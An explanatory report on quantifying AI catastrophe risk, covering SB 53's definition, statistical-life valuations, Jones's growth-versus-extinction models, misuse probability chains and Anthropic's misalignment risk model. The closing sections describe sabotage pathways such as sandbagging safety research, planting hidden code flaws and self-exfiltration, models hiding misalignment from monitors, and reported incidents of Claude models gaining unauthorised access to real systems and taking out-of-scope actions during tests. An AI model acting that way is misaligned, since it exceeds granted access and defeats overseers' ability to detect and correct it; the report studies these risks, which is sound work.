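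Official documents mostly treat loss of control as a means to other harms. Anthropic's policy covers whether AI systems could carry out sabotage that makes "a later global catastrophe" substantially and irreversibly more likely. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, lists a model evading its developer's control as one route to deaths or property damage. The law also requires developers to report some incidents in which nobody is hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

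People who value control both for itself and for the deaths it prevents can easily count those deaths twice. In an invented example, an option has a 0.1 percent probability of permanent loss of control, which would kill 400 million people on average. The decision-makers say that losing control would be as bad as 500 million deaths. If that figure includes the 400 million expected deaths, only 100 million is for the loss of control itself. The expected loss is then 0.001 × (400 + 100) million, equivalent to 500,000 deaths. An analyst who adds the full 500 million to the 400 million deaths would get 900,000.

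The opposite mistake is to treat control only as a means and then end the analysis too soon. If people lose control in year four and the deaths begin in year eight, a five-year analysis records no harm. The analyst can either extend the period or use loss of control as a proxy for what follows.

### How a definition of catastrophe decides what counts

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

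- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

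The numbers are partly a political choice. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The rule that the harm must come from a single incident probably matters more, because a thousand separate poisonings that each killed 40 people would cause 40,000 deaths without any reaching the threshold. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law concentrates on catastrophe rather than bias, misinformation or privacy. A lawful, nonviolent concentration of power would not count either.

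Anthropic's policy, in the version effective from July 2026, sets no general numerical threshold for "catastrophic risk". Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, and gives as examples "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It expressly declines to adopt any legal definition and leaves SB 53 to separate documents. The policy's only benchmark is for new chemical and biological weapons, where the harm must be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. The April version required harm far beyond that of COVID-19, so Anthropic lowered this threshold within three months. In June, Anthropic (2026) also recommended that governments adopt a definition in line with SB 53's, so it proposes one definition for the law and uses another in its own policy.

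An attack that killed 5,000 people would clearly be a catastrophe under SB 53. It would also qualify under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is unclear whether the attack would qualify under Anthropic's policy, but that policy's wording can cover a collapse of government that kills few people, which a death threshold would miss. The US emergency agency FEMA's definition of a catastrophic incident, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, quotes in a report, also includes extraordinary disruption to the environment, national morale and government functions.

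Other conditions also exclude outcomes. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company closely tracks a danger only if, among other things, it can measure the relevant capability and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. This keeps attention on dangers that tests can detect, but a slow loss of liberty could fail both conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI moved manipulation from this framework to its terms of service. OpenAI later included manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to comply with the European Union's code of practice.

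The threshold for catastrophe can change which of two options ranks as safer. Suppose option X has a 2 percent probability of an attack that kills 100 people and a 0.001 percent probability of extinction. Option Y has probabilities of 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent for the same outcomes. If catastrophe means more than 50 deaths, its probability is about 2 percent under X and 0.11 percent under Y, so Y looks much safer. If catastrophe means extinction, Y is ten times as likely as X to cause it. An analyst can avoid this reversal by estimating the probability of each level of harm separately and using the legal threshold only to decide what the developer must report.

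### Attributes for a release decision

The table below is one possible set for a release decision, with a period of ten years. Security has no row of its own because the analyst traces its effects on the other rows. Human control and political power have constructed scales. For control, 3 means that people can correct or shut down every important AI system, 2 means that they can do so only by accepting heavy losses, 1 means that they cannot do so for some powerful systems, and 0 means that they have lost control permanently. For power, 3 means that citizens can remove their leaders and that no company can defy the law, and 0 means that a small group rules with no realistic prospect of removal. The analyst can delete any row on which all the options score the same.

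| Attribute | Unit | Better if | How well analysts can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from accidents, attacks or AI systems | People killed, in bands from under 50 to billions | Lower | Well after a small event; only by forecast for the largest |
| Survival of humanity, apart from the deaths above | Yes or no | Yes | Only as a probability, with no past cases |
| Health | Healthy years of life gained or lost, apart from the deaths above | Higher | Well for one treatment; poorly for a general-purpose model |
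| Economic output | Dollars, with no value included for lives or health | Higher | Fairly well in total; the model's own share is hard to isolate |
| Human control | Scale from 0 to 3 | Higher | Poorly; tests cover abilities more than dependence |
| Distribution of power | Scale from 0 to 3 | Higher | By expert ratings, which will differ |
| Privacy and liberty | Person-years under unlawful surveillance or coercion | Lower | Partly; secret surveillance goes uncounted |
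| Knowledge, apart from its effects on health and output | Expert rating of new results open to others | Higher | Results are easy to count, but their importance is a judgement |

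## Putting values on the outcomes, including extinction

That table lists outcomes in people, dollars, years of life and points on a scale. An option that does better on some rows usually does worse on others, so the analyst needs a common unit to compare them. Of the conversions this requires, economists have the most practice with deaths to money.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, for example when they buy a safer car. *Updating Value per Statistical Life (VSL) Estimates for Inflation* (Robinson, Baxter and Raich, 2021) sets out the calculation. If the average person would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, the VSL is $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million. A group of 10,000 such people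 would together pay $10 million to reduce the expected number of deaths among them by one. The VSL does not measure what people would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

The US health department's central value of a statistical life for 2026 is $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The transport department's figure for 2025 is $14.2 million (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021, since updated). At $14.1 million per death, the $20 trillion catastrophe in the first decision tree is equivalent to about 1.4 million deaths.

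### Why multiplying by eight billion goes wrong

An analyst might multiply $14.1 million per statistical life by the world's 8 billion people and enter $113 quadrillion as the loss from extinction. That is close to a thousand times what the world produces in a year. The product has some meaning when the risk is tiny. An average American would pay about $14 for their own safety to remove a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, and 8 billion such payments total roughly $113 billion, one-millionth of the product.

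The calculation becomes unrealistic as the risk grows. It implies that each person would pay $141,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk, which is more than most people earn in a year, and $7 million to avoid a 50 percent risk. People can't pay more than they own to avoid a risk, but the amount they would demand to accept it has no such limit, because money would be of little use to them if they died. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* therefore calls the VSL a local measure and predicts that people would value escape from likely or certain death far more highly.

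The health department assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income. If an analyst applied that rule across countries, the death of someone with a tenth of the average American income would count a tenth as much as the death of someone with the average income. Using the American figure everywhere avoids this, but then the total no longer reflects what people would pay to reduce their risk of death.

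Extinction is also a shared loss. The value of a statistical life (VSL) adds up what each person would pay for their own safety, assuming everyone else goes on living, so it leaves out the loss of families, institutions and all later generations.

A sounder method is to express mass deaths as an equivalent fall in everyone's consumption, which cannot exceed 100 percent. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) did this for major pandemics using the value of a statistical life (VSL). They found that avoiding these pandemics would be worth giving up 10 percent or more of annual consumption.

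### Setting weights with trade-off questions

Outcomes such as human control are hard to value in money because nobody buys them. The alternative is Keeney's weighted sum, which scores an outcome on each attribute, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results. To find the weights, the analyst sets a worst and a best level for each attribute, scores them 0 and 1, and asks the decision-makers how much of one attribute they would give up for more of another.

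Suppose three attributes matter: deaths (from 10,000 down to none), economic gain (from nothing up to $100 billion) and human control (from level 2 to level 3 on the scale in the last section). The analyst asks two questions:

- How many deaths would you have to prevent for that to be exactly as good as gaining $100 billion? The decision-makers answer 8,000.
- How many would you have to prevent for that to be as good as keeping control at level 3 instead of letting it fall to level 2? They answer 22,000.

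Preventing all 10,000 deaths gets a provisional weight of 1, so the economic gain gets 0.8 and control gets 2.2. Dividing each by their total of 4 gives final weights of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.55. The first answer also implies a value of $12.5 million per death prevented, which the analyst can check against the official VSL. The estimates for the three options below are invented.

| Option | Expected deaths | Expected gain ($ billion) | Chance that control falls to level 2 | Weighted utility |
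|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 3,000 | 90 | 10% | 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.850 |
| Vetted access | 500 | 60 | 2% | 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.98 = 0.897 |
| Withhold | 200 | 0 | 1% | 0.25 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.55 × 0.99 = 0.790 |

Vetted access ranks first, and if the decision-makers keep their answer about control, full release overtakes it only when they value preventing a death at less than about $7 million. That figure is just inside the health department's range, so two people could both use official values and choose different options.

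A weight depends on the range of outcomes it covers. If the worst level for deaths were 8 billion instead of 10,000, the same two answers would lower the weight on economic gain from 0.20 to about one in a million. Nobody can reliably answer a question on that scale. An easier question is what chance of extinction would be worth taking for a stated benefit, though people have no practice with that one either. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to work out the answer from how people value years of their own lives.

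### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, imagines a society that can run advanced AI for T years and then switch it off. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g and humanity faces a yearly extinction risk d. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If humanity survives, everyone then consumes the same amount for ever. Expected utility is

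EU(T) = e^(−dT) × (N/r) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT)

The first term is the probability of survival. N is the number of people, r the discount rate, c₀ today's consumption and u(c) the utility of a year lived at consumption c. Extinction has a utility of zero.

Running the AI a little longer raises a survivor's yearly utility at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. It also costs d × u(c), because everyone might die. Society should stop when the gain equals the cost:

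g × c × u′(c) = d × u(c), or u(c) / [c × u′(c)] = g/d

The left side of the second equation is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 by spreading a VSL of $10 million over 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio today is roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and an extra year of life matters more. Society should therefore run the AI until the ratio reaches g/d. N and r cancel out because everyone shares in both the growth and the risk.

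Suppose utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With today's consumption as the unit, u(c) = 6 + log c, and the ratio is also 6 + log c. At 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, growth divided by risk (g/d) is 10, so log c must reach 4. Consumption then rises e⁴ ≈ 55-fold, which takes 4 ÷ 0.10 = 40 years. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67, so society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

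If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead, g/d is 5, which is below today's ratio of 6, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones says both risk figures are made up. Few experts could justify choosing 1 percent over 2 percent, yet with logarithmic utility that choice determines whether society should run the AI for 40 years or not at all.

### How fast extra wealth loses its value

The shape of the utility function matters as much as the risk. Jones describes this shape with γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher if extra consumption loses its value faster. In the table, growth is 10 percent and yearly risk is 1 percent throughout.

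| γ | Utility of a year | Consumption when AI stops | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

At γ = 2, a year of life today has a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Society would be risking all 6 units to gain at most one more.

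Jones's second model instead covers whether to adopt AI permanently when doing so carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent and 1 percent of people die each year. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, the highest acceptable risk is 35 percent when γ is almost 1, 4.9 percent when it is 2, and 1.9 percent when it is 3.

Even infinite consumption barely changes the last two figures. Under Jones's assumptions with γ = 2, a future with ordinary growth has a discounted utility of 325 units, compared with 350 if everyone became infinitely rich tomorrow. The highest acceptable extinction risk is therefore 1 − 325/350 = 7.1 percent. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility, so any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking. Jones finds that implication unappealing, and it seems a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility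 for such decisions.

Much of this caution disappears if AI also lengthens lives. If it halves the yearly death rate, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 percent at γ = 2 and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent at γ = 3. The risk is easier to accept because a rich person gains much more from another century of life than from a fourth television. Also, someone who cares only about staying alive has no reason to prefer dying of cancer to dying because of AI.

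The result depends on two assumptions that a decision-maker could reject. One is that a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people feel otherwise, and that this could justify more caution. The other is that the cures come only with the full extinction risk. A developer that gave access only to vetted medical researchers might get many of the cures at a much lower risk.

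People would also disagree about when to start. At γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, someone with average American consumption would refuse a yearly risk above 1.7 percent, while someone with half as much would accept up to 4 percent. The entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person does, Jones notes in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, his institute at Stanford.

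### Growth without AI, pauses and safety spending

In the first model, the economy stops growing when AI use ends, which makes ending it look worse than it is. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* lets consumption grow at 2 percent a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. With almost logarithmic utility, 10 percent annual growth with AI and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the optimal length of AI use falls from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total chance of extinction from about 31 percent to 14 percent.

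Houlden also allows a pause for safety work before the AI is switched on. In one version, each year of pause cuts the later yearly risk by 10 or 20 percent. In the original results, a pause was worthwhile only if extra wealth kept much of its value or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had returned choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile in cases where it originally appeared not to be. The faulty table is still in the post, and its pause lengths are unreliable.

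A pause may also prolong other dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object in *Existential Risk and Growth* that much of this literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, growth can lower the total risk by bringing safer technology sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP while facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American's share of a year's GDP. How much to spend then depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

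In the main case, AI carries a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Simply multiplying the VSL would be a mistake because each extra dollar of spending hurts more as consumption falls, which the model takes into account.

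Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, generally because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a given amount of safety spending removes, so these percentages are much less certain than the argument that some spending is worthwhile. That argument is a reason for someone choosing between release options to include one that delays release and pays for better safeguards.

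### People not yet born

Jones's spending figures count only people alive today. Also counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the best level of spending in the main case from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

Whether the analyst counts future people can also reverse a ranking. Suppose option X has a 0.1 percent chance of killing 4 billion people, after which humanity recovers, and option Y has a 0.04 percent chance of extinction. Counting only living people, X causes 4 million expected deaths and Y causes 3.2 million, so Y is better. If the analyst also counts 80 billion people who would otherwise live over the next several centuries, the expected loss from Y rises to about 35 million lives, and X is much better.

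Those who count future people argue that a good life matters equally whenever it is lived. Their opponents reply that someone who is never born loses nothing. No measurement can settle this, so an analyst should report the results both with and without future people. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who already exist.

Giving more weight to the future doesn't always favour caution. When Jones cuts the discount rate far enough to give distant generations nearly full weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because all those generations would live longer. In a simpler example from the same paper, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan. The population eventually doubles, so someone who maximizes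 total welfare would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction.

That conclusion assumes that twice as many equally good lives are twice as valuable. In the LessWrong post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) tests other assumptions. If AI doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year and every person counts equally, the acceptable risk is 52 percent. If additional people add less and less value, it can fall to 8 percent. An analyst who includes future people therefore has to specify both how much weight they get and how their number affects total value.

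### Fat tails and bounded utility

Each example so far has had one or two sizes of catastrophe. In *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, Weitzman (2007) considered what happens when nobody knows how bad the worst case could be, using climate change as the main example. An analyst estimating the spread of possible losses from limited data must allow for the spread being much wider than it looks. This gives the distribution a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger.

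In the invented table below, each loss is ten times as large as the one before but only five times less likely.

| Loss ($ trillion) | Probability | Probability × loss ($ billion) | Running total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.004% | 4 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.0008% | 8 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.00016% | 16 | 31 |
| 100,000 | 0.000032% | 32 | 63 |

If the table went on forever, the total would grow without limit, and no finite benefit could justify the risk. But if each loss were 20 times less likely than the one before, the total would never reach $2 billion.

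The usual reply is that utility has a lower bound, because the loss cannot grow once everyone is dead. This makes the expected loss finite, but the decision then depends on the loss assigned to extinction. If that loss is $10,000 trillion, somewhat less than a century of world output, the expected loss is $31 billion and a release worth $50 billion goes ahead. If it is $100,000 trillion, close to the value of a statistical life multiplied by the world's population, the expected loss is $63 billion and the same release is rejected.

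Jones's utility functions with γ above 1 have an upper bound but no lower bound. At γ = 2, utility is below zero, the value of extinction, when consumption is less than a seventh of today's American level, and it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. An analyst who uses this function to model famines or economic collapse has to add a floor, which sets how much worse than extinction a life can be.

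### From civilisation to a single model

Jones's models describe a society that can switch all advanced AI on or off and that ends up either richer or extinct. No developer faces that choice, and a single release may instead contribute to an attack that kills thousands or help a small group take power. A laboratory's incentives also differ from society's, as Jones (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

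An analyst could try to apply the stopping rule to one model by dividing its extra consumption by its extra risk. Suppose a release would permanently raise world consumption by 0.1 percent and add 0.01 percentage points to the chance of extinction. The ratio is 10, above the rule's threshold of 6, so the release looks worthwhile. But if a rival would provide the same benefit six months later, the release adds only half a year of higher consumption. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the permanent gain is worth 50 years of higher consumption, so only a hundredth of it is due to this release. The ratio falls to 0.1, far below 6, and the release no longer looks worthwhile. If the rival's model would also bring most of the same danger, this release adds less risk, and the ratio could rise above 6 again.

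## Estimating the probability of catastrophe under each option

The last example assumed that a release adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of extinction. For a real model, the analyst has to estimate that figure, although no such catastrophe has ever happened.

### What exactly to estimate

An analyst can estimate the probability of catastrophe only after specifying the harm, the period and the option. For example, the analyst could estimate the probability that at least one attack or accident kills more than 10,000 people in the next two years if the developer offers general hosted access with a stated set of filters and monitoring. The estimate depends on all three. A risk of 0.1 percent a year, for instance, comes to about 1 percent over ten years.

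The estimate should reflect how well safeguards work in practice, including times when they fail or are turned off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that the filters had been off for this traffic for eleven months. Contractors are a known group, so the added danger was probably modest. But if filters stop 99 percent of dangerous requests when they are on, and are off for 5 percent of traffic, the true failure rate is about 6 percent, six times what a test of the filters would suggest.

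### A chain of factors for misuse

Few people can say whether a probability is closer to 0.02 percent or 0.2 percent, but they may know something about its parts. For deliberate misuse, the analyst needs six:

- the number of groups that want to cause this much harm and might try (N);
- how many attempts each group makes per year (k);
- the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model (q₀);
- the chance that it succeeds with the model's help (q₁);
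- the share of attempts in which safeguards fail and the attackers get that help (f);
- the chance that a successful attack exceeds the harm threshold (h).

Over T years, the expected number of catastrophes is

λ = N × k × T × [f × q₁ + (1 − f) × q₀] × h

and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), which is almost equal to λ when λ is small.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 20 such groups each make one attempt every ten years, or four attempts in total over two years. Suppose also that 0.1 percent of attempts succeed without the model and 1 percent succeed with it, and that 5 percent of successful attacks kill more than 10,000 people.

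| Option | Attempts that get the model's help | Average chance of success | Probability of catastrophe in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0% | 0.10% | 0.020% |
| Vetted access | 1% | 0.109% | 0.022% |
| General hosted access | 10% | 0.19% | 0.038% |
| Open weights | 100% | 1% | 0.20% |

Withholding the model doesn't bring the probability to zero, because these groups can attack without it. In this example, the options differ only in how often attackers get help, but an option can also change other factors. If open weights encouraged another 20 groups to try, the probability under that option would double from 0.2 to 0.4 percent.

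Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer. Suppose half the groups are skilled, getting past the safeguards in 18 percent of attempts and then succeeding in 1.8 percent of those cases, while the other half have rates of 2 percent and 0.2 percent. The averages are still 10 percent and 1 percent, which multiply to 0.1 percent, but the actual share of attempts that get help and succeed is 0.164 percent, because the groups that get past the safeguards are mostly the ones that can use the help. The analyst should estimate each factor given the ones before it, or run the chain separately for each type of attacker.

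There is evidence for some factors, such as how much the model helps people plan an attack. Researchers can measure this by giving the model to one group and not to another, then comparing how they do. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference. That result applies only to the models of the time, so a far more capable model needs its own trial. Even a good trial can't show whether the same people would have found a more dangerous use for the model with another six months.

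Evidence on attackers is thinner. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and biological misuse. Only one case, of illicit distillation (using a model's outputs to train another), involved the company's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The report is useful evidence about who attempts misuse and what they want, but it can't be used to estimate a yearly rate of attempts, because Anthropic chose cases that were notable or novel and could only include activity it had detected.

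### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose an analyst estimates the probability of catastrophe by multiplying four factors, and the high end of each factor's range is ten times the low end. The best guesses multiply to 0.01 percent, but the product could be anywhere from 0.0001 percent to 1 percent, a range of 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. With the $20 trillion catastrophe from the first decision tree, the expected loss is between $20 million and $200 billion. A release worth $50 billion would clearly be justified if the expected loss were at the low end of that range, but not if it were at the high end.

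If the four errors are independent, they will rarely all point the same way. We can treat each tenfold range as a 90 percent interval with log-normal errors, so that an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. Combining the four errors then gives a 90 percent interval for the probability of catastrophe of 0.001 to 0.1 percent, a factor of about 100. The expected loss runs from $200 million to $20 billion, and the release looks worthwhile across that whole range.

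Expected value depends on the average probability over all these possibilities, which is higher than the best guess because the high values lie much further from it than the low ones. If the errors are independent, the average is about 0.027 percent and the expected loss is $5 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the average is about 0.4 percent, even after capping the probability at 100 percent. The expected loss is then close to $80 billion, and the release should not go ahead.

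The same four best guesses and ranges can support either choice, depending on whether the errors are related. They often will be, because an expert who underestimates what the model can do will probably also underestimate how much it would help and overestimate the safeguards' strength. The easiest method, multiplying only the best guesses, gives the lowest probability of catastrophe.

### From benchmark scores to risk estimates

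Developers test what their models can do far more often than they estimate what harm will follow. Researchers have begun to connect the two by asking experts to use test scores to estimate the factors in a risk model. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray et al., 2025) describes a pilot in which experts estimated probabilities using information from Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. The pilot suggested that the method was promising but needed improvement.

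Barrett, Murray and colleagues did this on a larger scale in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They modeled nine different cyberattacks, breaking each into steps using a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. For each, they estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the resulting damage. Some estimates came from human experts in a Delphi study, in which people answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Others came from language models simulating experts. Both the human experts and the simulated ones had AI models' scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, which tests models on real software flaws.

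The researchers then combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value from each factor's range and multiplies the values. This produces a spread of results instead of a single number. They found that AI made attacks faster and more effective and widened the range of targets, though the main reason differed by type of attack.

Breaking an attack into steps shows how modest help with each step can multiply the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 30 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.24 percent of the time. If a model raises each step's success rate to 40 percent, the attack succeeds 1.02 percent of the time, more than four times as often.

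Converting a score into a probability is the weakest step. A competition task has a known answer and nobody defending the system, so experts must judge how much of the skill carries over to a real attack. Language models can produce hundreds of estimates cheaply, but these can't be treated as independent opinions, because the models learned from much the same text and may make similar errors.

The choice of test also affects the estimate. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, compares two scores for Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release. On a general capabilities index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Experts who saw only the first result could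 estimate the danger very differently from experts who saw only the second. And once models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, their scores stop rising even if the risk keeps growing.

### Anthropic's model of misalignment risk

The misuse chain begins with a person who wants to cause harm. Misalignment may also lead a model to cause harm that nobody wanted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), as quoted by thezvi, defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it influences, or could plausibly influence, what the model does, and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles that Anthropic sets for the model. The definition excludes honest mistakes.

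In April, the company had used a simple split. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covered Claude Mythos Preview, estimated the risk that the model would attempt a harmful action and the risk that the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. It considered six pathways to harm. The August report, which mainly covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, has eight:

- holding back effort on safety research in general, or undermining particular pieces of it;
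- planting hidden flaws in code, or corrupting training data, to the benefit of later misaligned models;
- escaping from the company's computers, or running inside them without authorisation;
- undermining research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

The total is the expected harm from misalignment after mitigation. Anthropic divides it into harm through these eight pathways, harm through any other pathway, and harm from misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately engineered. It then divides the harm through the eight pathways by the kind of misalignment that causes it. The three kinds are known misalignment, which there is reason to think exists; unknown pervasive misalignment, which affects the model over a broad range of inputs; and unknown context-dependent misalignment, which appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

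For each kind, the expected harm is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that mitigation fails to prevent

The table sets out which of these Anthropic argues to be low.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because people have observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
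| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low in combination with the harm (Claim 4) | Covered by Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

The evidence differs from cell to cell. For known misalignment, Anthropic has examples of models taking objectionable actions, mostly to finish a task, and argues that these actions fall far short of catastrophe. For unknown pervasive misalignment, it offers four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, its knowledge of how it trained these models, and its tests of the finished models. It calls such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line alone, and "very unlikely" on all four together. Anthropic acknowledged in April that experience with earlier models is weaker evidence after a big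 jump in capability.

The case for mitigation rests largely on the idea that a model trying to cause serious harm would probably have to try many times, some attempts would be monitored, and staff would act once they caught one. This argument is weaker for irreversible harm, which Anthropic treats separately. Another doubt, raised by thezvi, is that dangerous conduct might look much like the misbehaviour that developers already detect and tolerate.

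### Why the argument leans on one claim

Most of the cells in the table depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, although the claim doesn't fill any cell itself. A covert capability is the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control its models. Anthropic's evidence for this claim is that the models did poorly on tests of such abilities. Much of the other evidence is that nobody has seen signs of severe misalignment, which means little if a model could hide them.

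An invented example shows how much depends on this. Before looking at any evidence, an analyst puts the chance of severe pervasive misalignment at 5 percent. Tests and monitoring would reveal it 95 percent of the time, never raise a false alarm, and find nothing. The chance falls to

(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 0.26 percent

If the model could hide well enough that the same checks would reveal it only 10 percent of the time, finding nothing would lower the chance only from 5 percent to 4.5 percent, which is 17 times as high as it would be if the model didn't hide. Hiding would also weaken mitigation, because staff can't stop what they don't see. If the share of harm that gets through rose from 30 to 90 percent as well, the two changes together would make this part of the total about 50 times as large.

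According to thezvi, Anthropic says that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. thezvi thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but rejects Claim 6 because it is doubtful that anyone has mitigated pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it does not independently test the report's evidence.

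Staff can also miss things that no model has tried to hide. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That result is reassuring about what happened, but months passed before anyone looked, which is evidence against assuming that staff will detect incidents promptly.

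Anthropic published the risk report before it had reviewed the transcripts of another incident. The UK AI Security Institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. That is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent, and it is one of the few measured frequencies relevant to this model of risk. It belongs in the row for known misalignment and is the rate for only one kind of test, run without normal safeguards. Estimating the probability of catastrophe from it requires several more factors that nobody has measured.

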